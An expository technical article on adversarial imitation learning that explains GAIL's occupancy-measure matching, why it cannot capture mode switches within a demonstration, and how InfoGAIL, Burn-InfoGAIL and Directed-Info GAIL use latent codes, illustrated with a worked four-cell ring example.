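# Adversarial imitation learning with latent options that switch within a demonstration

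## What adversarial imitation learning matches, and why changes of mode escape it

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of a demonstrator performing the task. Each recording, called a demonstration or trajectory, is a sequence of states (such as a car's position and speed) and the actions the demonstrator took in them. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) contrasts imitation learning, which has no rewards to learn from, with reinforcement learning from stored data, where the records include rewards and the learner may depart from the recorded behaviour to earn more of them.

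Behavioural cloning, the oldest approach, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs a lot of data, because small errors carry the learner into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a cost or reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then computes a policy for it. This takes a lot of computation, since many such algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every round. Adversarial imitation learning avoids that inner problem. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses the classifier's output to train the learner. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, usually shortened to GAIL.

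Many demonstrations contain more than one way of behaving, or mode. For example, a driver keeps to a lane and then overtakes, or a robot arm reaches and then grasps. The recordings seldom have labels showing where one mode ends and the next begins. Several descendants of GAIL try to find the modes without labels by giving the policy a hidden discrete input. They need this input because GAIL compares only how often each state-action pair occurs, which leaves out the order of the pairs.

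### Policies and occupancy measures

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Such a policy is memoryless, whereas a history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened earlier.

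The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ gives a probability distribution, which the comparisons below use. For behaviour that never ends, the long-run share of steps spent on each pair gives a distribution without discounting.

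*The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, shows that when rewards depend only on single steps, a policy's expected discounted reward is the sum over all state-action pairs of $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ times the reward for that pair. Two behaviours with the same occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ therefore earn the same expected return under any such reward. This is a good reason to match occupancy measures, but it also means that evaluating by return alone cannot reveal a difference between the two behaviours.

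### The GAIL objective and its training loop

GAIL sets a policy $\pi$ against a discriminator $D$, a classifier that takes one state-action pair and outputs its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. With $\rho_E$ for the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the discriminator's score is

$$V(\pi, D) = \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_\pi(s,a) \log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a) \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big).$$

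Updates to the discriminator raise this score and updates to the policy lower it, so that the whole objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; V(\pi, D) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The last term rewards randomness: $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's action choices, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets its weight.

Training alternates between the two players. The current policy runs in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories, called rollouts. A gradient step then updates the discriminator to better separate the pairs in these rollouts from the pairs in the demonstrations. A reinforcement learning step then updates the policy, using $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost of each pair, which favors actions that look like the demonstrator's over actions that look like the learner's own. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for this step, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.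 Reinforcement learning is necessary because the environment is a black box and gradients do not pass through it, as *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) points out.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had already worked out what such a game minimises, for images and other data without a time dimension. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator depends only on the ratio of two frequencies:

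$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}.$$

(Goodfellow and colleagues label the classes the other way round, so their formula has the data in the numerator.) Putting $D^*$ back into the objective, and leaving the entropy term aside, gives

$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \log 4.$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$, which is not symmetric in $p$ and $q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric because it compares both distributions with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$ and averages the results: $\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to $\log 2$ (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). The game's value therefore lies between $-\log 4$, where the best discriminator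 outputs one half for every pair, and 0, where the two behaviours have no pair in common. Ho and Ermon omit the factors of one half and the constant, giving $D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) also uses. The minimising policy is the same if $\lambda$ and the scale of the occupancies are the same.

Matching occupancies worked very well on the tasks that Ho and Ermon chose. They ran nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a three-dimensional humanoid. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, a reaching arm. GAIL needed about as many environment steps as TRPO had used to train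 the demonstrators from the true costs. Each demonstrator was a policy trained on a single cost function for its task, and none of the experiments tested a demonstrator that behaves differently in the same state at different times.

### Variation between demonstrations and variation within one

Human recordings vary in two ways. Li and colleagues had in mind variation between people, where demonstrators with different skills and habits contribute to one pool and each keeps to one style. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes variation within a recording, where a driver goes straight, changes lanes, turns and brakes, in an order and for durations that depend on the route and the traffic. A single label per recording can describe the first kind of variation, but the second needs a label that changes during the recording.

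GAIL uses neither label. Its discriminator receives state-action pairs one at a time, and Li and colleagues explicitly treat a trajectory as a set of such pairs. Whether this loses anything depends on what the state includes. If it includes the positions of the robot's hand and the object, "reach" and "grasp" seldom both apply in the same state, and a memoryless policy can do both in the right order. Problems arise when the same state calls for different actions in different modes.

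### A ring of four cells

We can calculate the loss exactly in a small example invented for illustration; its figures come from no published experiment. Four cells, numbered 0 to 3, form a circle. The state is the current cell, and the two actions are a step clockwise (from 0 towards 1) and a step anticlockwise. The demonstrator starts in cell 0, walks one clockwise lap (0–1–2–3–0), then one anticlockwise lap (0–3–2–1–0), and repeats this forever.

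Every eight steps, the demonstrator leaves each cell twice, once in each direction, so each of the eight cell-direction pairs has a long-run frequency of 1/8.

Suppose a walker with no memory tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its direction. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each cell and leaves in each direction half the time, so each cell-direction pair again has frequency 1/8. The best discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the divergence is zero, so the walker is a perfect imitation by GAIL's measure. The entropy term also favors this walker, since no policy is more random than a fair coin. Yet starting from cell 0, it completes the demonstrator's eight-step pattern with probability $(1/2)^8 = 1/256$.

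No other memoryless policy does better. Suppose the walker goes clockwise from cell $i$ with probability $p_i$. The pattern uses each direction once in each cell, so its probability is the product of the four terms $p_i(1-p_i)$. Each term is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/256. Half of the recorded actions in every cell go in each direction, so behavioural cloning with a memoryless policy also learns the fair coin, and the problem is therefore not caused by the adversarial game.

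GAIL does react when a mode is missing altogether. Against an imitator that only ever walks clockwise, the best discriminator outputs 2/3 on the clockwise pairs and a value near 0 on the anticlockwise ones, the divergence is about 0.22 (the maximum is 0.69), and the next policy update favours anticlockwise steps. What escapes it is when to use which mode. At least four quite different behaviours share the same table of frequencies:

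| Behaviour on the ring | Frequency of each cell-direction pair | Share of steps that reverse the previous direction | Chance of the eight-step pattern from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating laps (the demonstrator) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Coin toss before each lap | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Coin toss once per demonstration | 1/8, pooled over many demonstrations | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss at every step | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/256 |

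In the third row, direction varies only between recordings, with half going clockwise throughout and half anticlockwise. In the first two rows, it varies within a recording. GAIL has the same optimum when trained on any of the four rows, which is to choose the direction by a coin toss at every step.

### The general fact

The ring is no freak. For any demonstrator, however elaborate its memory, and any distribution of starting states, some memoryless policy has exactly the same discounted occupancy measure. The lecture notes give the construction. If $\nu(s,a)$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $\nu(s) = \sum_a \nu(s,a)$ is the total for a state, the matching policy is

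$$\pi'(a|s) = \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\nu(s)},$$

with any choice of action in states that the demonstrator never visits. In words, the imitator takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in that state, averaged over all the occasions on which the demonstrator was there.

The proof is short. Whatever the demonstrator remembers, the environment responds only to the current state and action. Its state frequencies must therefore satisfy

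$$\nu(s') = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the starting distribution. Replace $\nu(s,a)$ by $\nu(s)\,\pi'(a|s)$, which is the same number, and the equation becomes the one that determines the state frequencies of $\pi'$. For $\gamma$ below 1 it has a single solution, so the two tables agree.

Discounting shifts the numbers on the ring slightly, because the demonstrator always begins with a clockwise lap and early steps weigh more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the matching policy goes clockwise with probability 0.510 in cells 0 and 2, 0.515 in cell 1 and 0.505 in cell 3. It completes the pattern no more often than a policy that goes clockwise with probability 0.5 in every cell. A different starting distribution would change these probabilities, and the lecture notes stress that the matching policy depends on that distribution.

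Borkar proved the equivalence for countable state spaces in 1988, according to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), which covers a more general setting. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) gives a general treatment that includes continuous state spaces, which most robots and cars have, and shows that the equivalence can fail when the occupancy is infinite. With discounting, the total occupancy is finite, so this exception does not apply to GAIL.

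Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. The theorem covers memoryless policies, the only kind their analysis admits, so matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure guarantees the right policy only if the demonstrator is memoryless. If the demonstrator uses memory to switch modes, GAIL returns the one memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. More demonstrations, a larger discriminator or longer training cannot fix this, because the divergence between the two occupancy measures is already zero.

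### Putting the memory back

The demonstrations contain the missing information. On the ring, a classifier that received two successive pairs would quickly detect the coin-tosser, because half of the coin-tosser's successive pairs never occur in the demonstrations. An example is a clockwise step from cell 0 followed by an anticlockwise step from cell 1.

One could therefore add part of the history to the state. In the ring, the direction of the last step is enough, since arriving in cell 0 clockwise means that an anticlockwise lap comes next. For a driver, it is harder to know how much history is enough. The driver may have decided to overtake many seconds ago, with little sign of that decision in the last few camera frames, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

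Options are a more compact form of memory. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced them in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* as policies that run over a period of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. Informally, an option has a low-level policy, which chooses actions while the option is active, and a termination rule, which determines when it ends. A high-level policy then chooses the next option. The ring demonstrator needs two options, one that always steps clockwise and one that always steps anticlockwise. Each ends on the return to cell 0, and the high-level policy then picks the other. The active option fully determines the next step.

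The options are easy to name here, but they may not be elsewhere. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey the many methods for finding options and similar structure, and write that it is still unclear what makes such structure good.

Giving the imitator options does not resolve the ambiguity either, because a policy over options is still a history-dependent policy, one of the cases that *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) names. In the second row of the table, an imitator has the two correct options and a high-level policy that chooses between them by a fair coin flip. It walks only whole laps, but in random order, and its cell-direction frequencies are still 1/8 each. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives this ambiguity as the reason for including the options in what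 the discriminator compares.

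## One latent code per trajectory: InfoGAIL

InfoGAIL, by Li and colleagues, gives the policy a simple form of memory, a discrete latent code $c$. The algorithm draws the code once before each rollout and keeps it until the rollout ends, so the policy becomes $\pi(a|s,c)$. A fixed code suits the case Li and colleagues had in mind, where each recording comes from one expert with one style. They assume that the prior $p(c)$, including the number of codes, is known before training. The algorithm learns which code stands for which behaviour.

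Giving the policy a code as an extra input does not ensure that it uses the code. On the ring, a walker that ignores its code and tosses a fair coin at every step still has zero divergence from the demonstrator. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) addressed the same problem in image generators, which can produce the same range of images for every code, by rewarding mutual information between the code and the output. InfoGAIL applies this reward to rollouts.

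### A lower bound on mutual information

The mutual information between the code and a rollout $\tau$ is

$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c|\tau).$$

Here $H(c) = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ measures the uncertainty about the code before seeing the rollout, and $H(c|\tau)$ measures the uncertainty after. The difference is zero if the code doesn't affect the policy and reaches its maximum, $H(c)$, if every rollout uniquely identifies its code.

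Computing $H(c|\tau)$ requires the true posterior $P(c|\tau)$, which is hard to obtain. A posterior network $Q(c|\tau)$ therefore approximates it. For any one rollout,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(\cdot|\tau)}[\log P(c|\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(\cdot|\tau)}[\log Q(c|\tau)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot|\tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot|\tau)\big).$$

The last term is never negative. Dropping it, averaging over rollouts and adding $H(c)$ gives

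$$I(c;\tau) \;\ge\; L_I(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\, \tau \sim \pi(\cdot|\cdot,c)}[\log Q(c|\tau)] + H(c).$$

Although the derivation uses codes drawn from the unknown posterior, the final formula can be evaluated without them. Drawing a code first and then running the policy produces code-rollout pairs with the same joint distribution, so the formula can use the code that generated each rollout. The technique goes back to *The IM Algorithm* by Barber and Agakov, which used it to maximise the information sent over noisy channels.

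Suppose there are two equally likely codes and the posterior network always gives the right one probability 0.9. Then $H(c) = \log 2 = 0.693$ and $\log 0.9 = -0.105$, so the bound is $0.693 - 0.105 = 0.588$ nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The true mutual information is 0.693, since the right code always gets the higher probability. The bound is 0.105 lower because the network gives that code probability 0.9 instead of 1. If the code given probability 0.9 is right only nine times in ten, the average of $\log Q$ falls to $-0.325$ and the bound to 0.368.

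Mutual information cannot exceed $H(c)$, so the bound is exact once it reaches that value. Chen and colleagues saw this on images of handwritten digits, where the bound quickly rose to about 2.30, which is $H(c) = \log 10$ for ten equally likely codes.

### The objective and the training loop

InfoGAIL subtracts the bound from GAIL's objective:

$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_D \; V(\pi,D) - \lambda_1 L_I(\pi,Q) - \lambda_2 H(\pi).$$

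The weight $\lambda_1$ controls how strongly training rewards recognisable codes, and $\lambda_2$ is the entropy weight that GAIL already had. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of codes from the prior.
2. Run the policy once for each code, holding the code fixed for the whole rollout.
3. Update the discriminator as in GAIL, on equally many pairs from the rollouts and the demonstrations.
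4. Train the posterior network to predict, from the rollout pairs, which code produced them. This is ordinary classification, since the algorithm drew the codes itself and has the answers.
5. Update the policy as in GAIL, but with $\lambda_1 \log Q(c|s,a)$ added to the reward $-\log D(s,a)$ for each pair.

The posterior network learns only from the learner's own rollouts. The demonstrations have no codes and affect training only through the discriminator, which does not receive the code either. The discriminator therefore compares the demonstrations with rollouts pooled across all codes. The mutual-information term rewards any difference between codes that the posterior network can detect, whether or not it resembles a difference between the experts. *Situated GAIL* (2019) also points out that InfoGAIL can represent several policies but not several reward functions.

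For their experiments, Li and colleagues initialised the policy by behavioural cloning. They also replaced the classifier with a Wasserstein critic, which outputs a score instead of a probability, partly to reduce mode dropping.

### Predicting the code from a single step

The bound uses $Q(c|\tau)$, but steps 4 and 5 use $Q(c|s,a)$. Li and colleagues made this simplification because processing whole trajectories takes too much computation, especially when the observations are images. The resulting bound is looser but still valid, since a state-action pair sampled from a rollout cannot contain more information about the code than the rollout does.

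Suppose that on the ring, one code steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. One step taken at random from a long walk carries 0.368 nats of information about the code, and eight successive steps carry 0.688, almost the maximum. A posterior network that receives single steps therefore misses nearly half of the available information, and the policy can raise its reward by exaggerating the difference between codes at every step.

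A trajectory posterior need not be complicated. When the code is fixed and the policy is memoryless, the transition probabilities cancel and

$$P(c|\tau) \propto p(c)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t,c),$$

which is a product of one factor per step. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) proves a similar result for inferring a demonstrator's goal, where a product of per-step posteriors is general enough to include the true one. InfoGAIL never forms such a product during training, and rewards each pair separately.

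A second problem arises once behaviours have memory. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) studies a related setting without demonstrations, in which an agent learns behaviours that a decoder can tell apart. It avoids decoders that add up per-step scores, because these may fail to distinguish behaviours that visit the same states in different orders. On the ring, "clockwise lap first, then alternate" and "anticlockwise lap first, then alternate" differ from the first step, but their long-run state-action frequencies are identical, so $Q(c|s,a)$ can do no better than one half. InfoGAIL's own policies cannot produce this case, because a memoryless policy with a fixed code cannot alternate laps.

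Achiam and colleagues also hid the actions from their decoder, so that the agent could not signal its code through actions that don't affect the environment. InfoGAIL's posterior network does receive the actions. InfoGAIL's discriminator penalises signals that look unlike the demonstrations, but the agent would still earn the reward for small signals that the discriminator misses.

### Three circles and two manoeuvres

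In the first test, a point moved at constant speed in a plane. The demonstrations contained three kinds of circle-like path. The policy received the last five positions and a code with three equally likely values. InfoGAIL learned one kind of circle for each value of the code. Behavioural cloning drifted off the paths. GAIL, which had the same architecture without the mutual-information reward, drew circles but did not separate the three kinds.

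Li and colleagues show these results as plots. In *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022) later scored InfoGAIL on the same task. They matched codes to modes as favourably as possible and scored each code with the true reward for its mode. InfoGAIL scored 766 and the expert 998. The gap was far wider on simulated robots. For a four-legged robot that walks either forwards or backwards, InfoGAIL scored 221 against the expert's 1,069, and with six walking directions it scored −15 against 1,032. Vahabpour and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which came close to the expert on these three tasks, and they may not have tuned InfoGAIL as carefully. Still, every demonstration they used keeps to one mode, which is the case InfoGAIL was designed for.

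The driving experiments used TORCS, a racing simulator. The policy received camera images, the car's velocity, its last two actions and its accumulated damage. In the "turn" task, the human driver took a bend in the inside or outside lane. In the "pass" task, the driver overtook another car on the left or right. There were 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each. The code had two equally likely values, which by the end of training produced clearly different trajectories in both tasks, with a few exceptions.

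Li and colleagues checked whether the codes corresponded to the driver's modes by applying the posterior network to state-action pairs from the demonstrations. On "pass", it assigned 81.9% of pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for K-means, a standard clustering method that did little better than chance, and 90.8% for a convolutional network trained with labels. On "turn", InfoGAIL classified almost every pair correctly. These scores are for individual pairs, so they do not measure how many whole manoeuvres a vote over all 100 frames would classify correctly.

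Plain GAIL failed on "pass". Its car overtook on the right and then, with the other car already behind it, swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's reliance on single state-action pairs, the same weakness that the ring isolates. The roles are reversed from the ring, though, because each driver stayed on one side while GAIL switched modes within the rollout. Holding the code fixed counteracts such switches because it lets the policy learn each side as a separate trajectory.

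The paper also compares how far the car travels on average before an accident. The full set of techniques reached 1,227, against 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for the human driver. These runs test the Wasserstein critic, the replay buffer (which reuses earlier rollouts) and an added reward for driving faster. Without that reward, the distance fell to 1,124, below the human's. None of the runs used a latent code, so they provide no evidence about modes.

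Reviewers at NIPS 2017, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked what happens when the number of codes doesn't match the number of modes. The experiments didn't test this, because each one that used codes had exactly as many codes as modes. One reviewer also objected to describing the manoeuvres in "turn" and "pass" as driving styles.

### The ring with a fixed code

On the ring, InfoGAIL could use two equally likely codes, with the policy always stepping clockwise under the first and always anticlockwise under the second. The direction is then chosen at random once per rollout. Pooled over rollouts, the policy's state-action pairs have the same frequencies as the demonstrator's, so the divergence is zero. The direction of any single step identifies the code, so the mutual information is $\log 2$, the maximum for two codes. Both terms of the objective are therefore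 optimal, even though no rollout ever reverses direction.

| Behaviour under two equally likely codes | Divergence from the demonstrator | Mutual information (nats) | Chance of the eight-step pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at every step, whatever the code | 0 | 0 | 1/256 |
| Clockwise for ever, or anticlockwise for ever | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Back and forth over cells 0–1–2, or over cells 0–3–2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

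Measured by the eight-step pattern, the policy that makes full use of its codes is a worse imitation than the coin-tosser.

The posterior network does better than the policy because it would label every step of a clockwise lap in a demonstration with one code and every step of an anticlockwise lap with the other, dividing the recording exactly where the demonstrator reverses direction. The policy lacks only a rule for changing the code, which in this example should happen at each return to cell 0. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by letting the code change during the rollout.

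The objective also does not guarantee codes that match the two directions. In the last row of the table, the first code keeps the walker in cells 0, 1 and 2, where it turns round at each end and picks either direction with equal probability in cell 1. The second code does the same on the other side, over cells 0, 3 and 2. Each code uses four of the eight pairs equally often and the two sets do not overlap, so the divergence is again zero and the mutual information is again $\log 2$. These codes divide the ring by place instead of direction, and no demonstrator behaved like either of them. Any positive weight on the entropy of actions given the code makes the objective prefer them to the codes that match the directions, because half of their steps are random.

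### Changing the code by hand

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017). They call the code an intention $i$ and start from a different aim, which is that actions should be varied when the intention is unknown and predictable once it is given. They therefore maximise $H(\pi(a|s)) - H(\pi(a|s,i))$, which is the mutual information between intention and action in a given state. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how multimodal a policy is.

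Their derivation ends with the same extra reward as InfoGAIL's, $\log p(i|s,a)$, but it assumes that the state alone carries no information about the intention. When different intentions lead to different states, the reward also encourages the policy to visit different states.

The training data were shuffled state-action pairs, which suits a method that ignores order. A simulated arm learned to reach two or four targets, one for each intention. Without the extra reward, it reached only one of the two and two of the four. A two-legged walker learned to run forwards, run backwards and jump, but without the extra reward it only jumped. A humanoid learned to run forwards and to balance almost as well as the experts, but ran backwards less well.

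In one experiment, the arm had a single target and two intentions. The demonstrations reached the target in one consistent way, but the policy learned two different routes. Hausman and colleagues present this as discovering alternative ways to do a task. It also means that learning two distinct codes doesn't prove the demonstrations contain two modes.

Their last experiment comes closest to a change of mode. A robot arm had to grasp a block and then push it to a goal. The policy learned a grasping intention and a pushing intention, and when the experimenters changed the intention by hand after the grasp, the arm pushed the block to the goal. So a policy trained with fixed codes can sometimes act sensibly after its code changes. But grasping and pushing were demonstrated in separate recordings, which a NIPS (2017) reviewer noted is much easier than finding the boundary inside one recording.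 Another reviewer noted that the method has no mechanism for switching.

### Inferring the code from the demonstrator's first steps

A randomly drawn code can cause problems even when no driver changes mode. If a simulated driver takes over from a recorded one mid-journey, a random code may turn a cautious driver into an aggressive one. In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017) therefore infer the code from the stretch just before the handover, which they call the burn-in demonstration. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, predicts a code for each state-action pair in that stretch, and the policy then drives with the most frequently predicted code.

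With this change, the posterior network selects the codes that it later has to predict, so it can make the task trivial by always selecting the same one. To prevent this, Kuefler and Kochenderfer reward the network for using all codes equally often. Without that reward, its predictions became perfectly accurate, but its codes had no relation to the drivers' styles.

Burn-InfoGAIL was tested on an oval track with four types of simulated driver (aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating), using 960 training demonstrations of five seconds each. Inferred codes were compared with the true driver types using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. On new demonstrations, Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16. A classifier trained with labels scored 0.95, so the recordings contained much more information about the types than either method extracted.

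In 30-second drives, Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the recorded drivers' speed and position for the longest time. It was in collision for 6.1% of time steps, compared with 9.9% for InfoGAIL, but off the road for 7.4%, compared with InfoGAIL's 3.3%.

Burn-InfoGAIL assumes that each driver has one fixed style, and this assumption fails on the ring. If the burn-in demonstration is the first lap, all four steps indicate the clockwise code, so the policy starts a second clockwise lap at the point where the demonstrator turns back.

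## A latent code that changes at each step: Directed-Info GAIL

Sharma and colleagues' Directed-Info GAIL gives the policy a new code $c_t$ at every step. The code represents the current sub-task, such as changing lanes or braking. A high-level policy chooses $c_t$ from the previous code and the current state, and then the low-level policy $\pi(a_t|s_t,c_t)$ chooses the action. InfoGAIL has no rule for changing codes, and the high-level policy provides one.

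InfoGAIL draws its codes from a fixed prior and needs its posterior network only during training. In Directed-Info GAIL, the posterior network predicts the current code from the behaviour so far, so it can also serve as the high-level policy, choosing the code while the policy runs. Sharma and colleagues replace mutual information with a related quantity, directed information, to allow this second use.

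### Why mutual information needs the future

For a sequence of codes $c = (c_1,\dots,c_T)$, the mutual information with the trajectory contains one term per step:

$$I(\tau;c) = H(c) - \sum_t H(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau).$$

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty about $c_t$ that remains given the earlier codes and the whole trajectory, including the states and actions after time $t$. A posterior network for this bound, $Q(c_t|c_{1:t-1},\tau)$, would need those later states and actions as input. They are available during training because the rollout is complete before the network processes it, but they are not yet available to a car deciding whether to overtake.

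Some later methods avoid the problem by training a separate high-level policy. Sharma and colleagues instead choose a measure whose posterior depends only on the past.

### Directed information

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, credit the definition to James Massey (1990) and its origins to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his measures to the behaviour of two monkeys. For two sequences $X$ and $Y$ of length $n$,

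$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X_{1:t};\, Y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term is the amount that $X$ up to time $t$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y_t$, beyond what the earlier values of $Y$ already do. Replacing $X_{1:t}$ with the full sequence $X_{1:n}$ would give ordinary mutual information, so directed information is never larger. The difference is the information that flows the other way, from earlier values of $Y$ to later values of $X$:

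$$I(X;Y) = I(X \to Y) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(Y_{1:t-1};\, X_t \mid X_{1:t-1}).$$

Marko was the first to discuss this conservation of information, according to Tsur and colleagues, and Massey later formalised it.

Sharma and colleagues take $X$ to be the trajectory and $Y$ the codes, which gives

$$I(\tau \to c) = H(c) - \sum_t H(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t}), \qquad \tau_{1:t} = (s_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s_t).$$

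The trajectory up to time $t$ ends with the current state and leaves out the current action $a_t$. $I(\tau \to c)$ does not include the influence of the codes on the actions, because that influence flows in the other direction, from $c$ to $\tau$.

Directed information measures how much the trajectory so far adds to the prediction of a code switch, beyond what the earlier codes provide. The ring calculations here illustrate this and do not come from the paper. Suppose the demonstrator starts in a random cell, walks clockwise, and reverses at each return to cell 0, with one code for each direction. The first reversal comes after one, two, three or four steps with equal probability, so the code sequence has an entropy of $\log 4 = 1.386$ nats. Anyone who can also observe the walker's position can predict every reversal, so the directed information is 1.386 nats too. If the demonstrator always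 starts in cell 0, the code changes every four steps. The earlier codes are then enough to predict the next one, and the directed information is 0.

### The bound and its sampling step

As in InfoGAIL, replacing the unknown posterior with a network $Q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(\tau \to c) \;\ge\; L_D(\pi,Q) = H(c) + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t})\big].$$

Directed-Info GAIL replaces InfoGAIL's $L_I$ with $L_D$ in the objective and still optimises $\pi$ and $Q$ together. In practice, Sharma and colleagues leave out $H(c)$.

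To estimate the expectation, Directed-Info GAIL draws a code sequence from a prior $p(c_{1:t})$ and runs the policy under it. The paper justifies this on the grounds that $c_t$ cannot affect the states up to time $t$. Although $c_t$ does not cause those states, it can still carry information about them, because the code depends on the state in the paper's own model. On the ring, for example, a change of code reveals that the walker is in cell 0, even though the change did not put it there.

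If the algorithm draws the codes beforehand, without regard to the rollout, the states up to time $t$ carry no information about $c_t$ beyond what the earlier codes carry. The directed information in those rollouts is then zero for every policy, apart from anything a shared starting state reveals. The term $\log Q$ can still train the policy usefully, but by rewarding agreement with the network $Q$, so it matters how $Q$ gets its codes.

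### Learning the codes by imitating actions

Training has two stages. The first fits a variational autoencoder to the demonstrations, without running the policy in the environment. An autoencoder of this kind has an encoder, which produces a latent variable, and a decoder, which reconstructs data from it. Here the encoder is $Q(c_t|c_{t-1},s_t)$, the decoder is a policy $\pi(a_t|s_t,c_t)$, and the loss is

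$$-\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim Q}\big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t,c_t)\big] + \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(c_t|c_{t-1},s_t)\,\|\,p(c_t|c_{1:t-1})\big).$$

The reconstruction term is behavioural cloning with a code as an extra input. The divergence term penalises codes that are unlikely under the prior over code sequences.

The decoder has to reconstruct the action, which this encoder, unlike an ordinary one, does not receive. The code therefore cannot copy the action, and it helps the decoder only by carrying information from the past that the current state lacks. On the ring with alternating laps, that information is the direction of the current lap.

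Discrete codes create a technical difficulty, because gradients do not pass through the choice of one code out of several. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the choice with a smooth mixture. It adds random noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each code $i$ and computes

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log Q_i + g_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log Q_j + g_j)/T\big)}.$$

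At a high temperature $T$, the weights $\tilde c_i$ spread over all the codes. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one code, which is distributed as a true sample from $Q$. Sharma and colleagues lower the temperature from 5.0 to 0.1 during training.

### Training the policy with the encoder frozen

The second stage keeps the weights of $Q$ fixed and trains the policy adversarially:

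1. Run $Q$ along the demonstrations to obtain code sequences.
2. Run the policy in the environment under these sequences.
3. Update the discriminator as in GAIL. It compares state-action pairs and does not receive the codes.
4. Update the policy with GAIL's reward plus $\lambda_1 \log Q(c_t|c_{t-1},s_t)$.

Sharma and colleagues update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO. The weight $\lambda_1$ is between 0.001 and 0.1, depending on the task. After training, $Q$ determines the codes as the policy runs.

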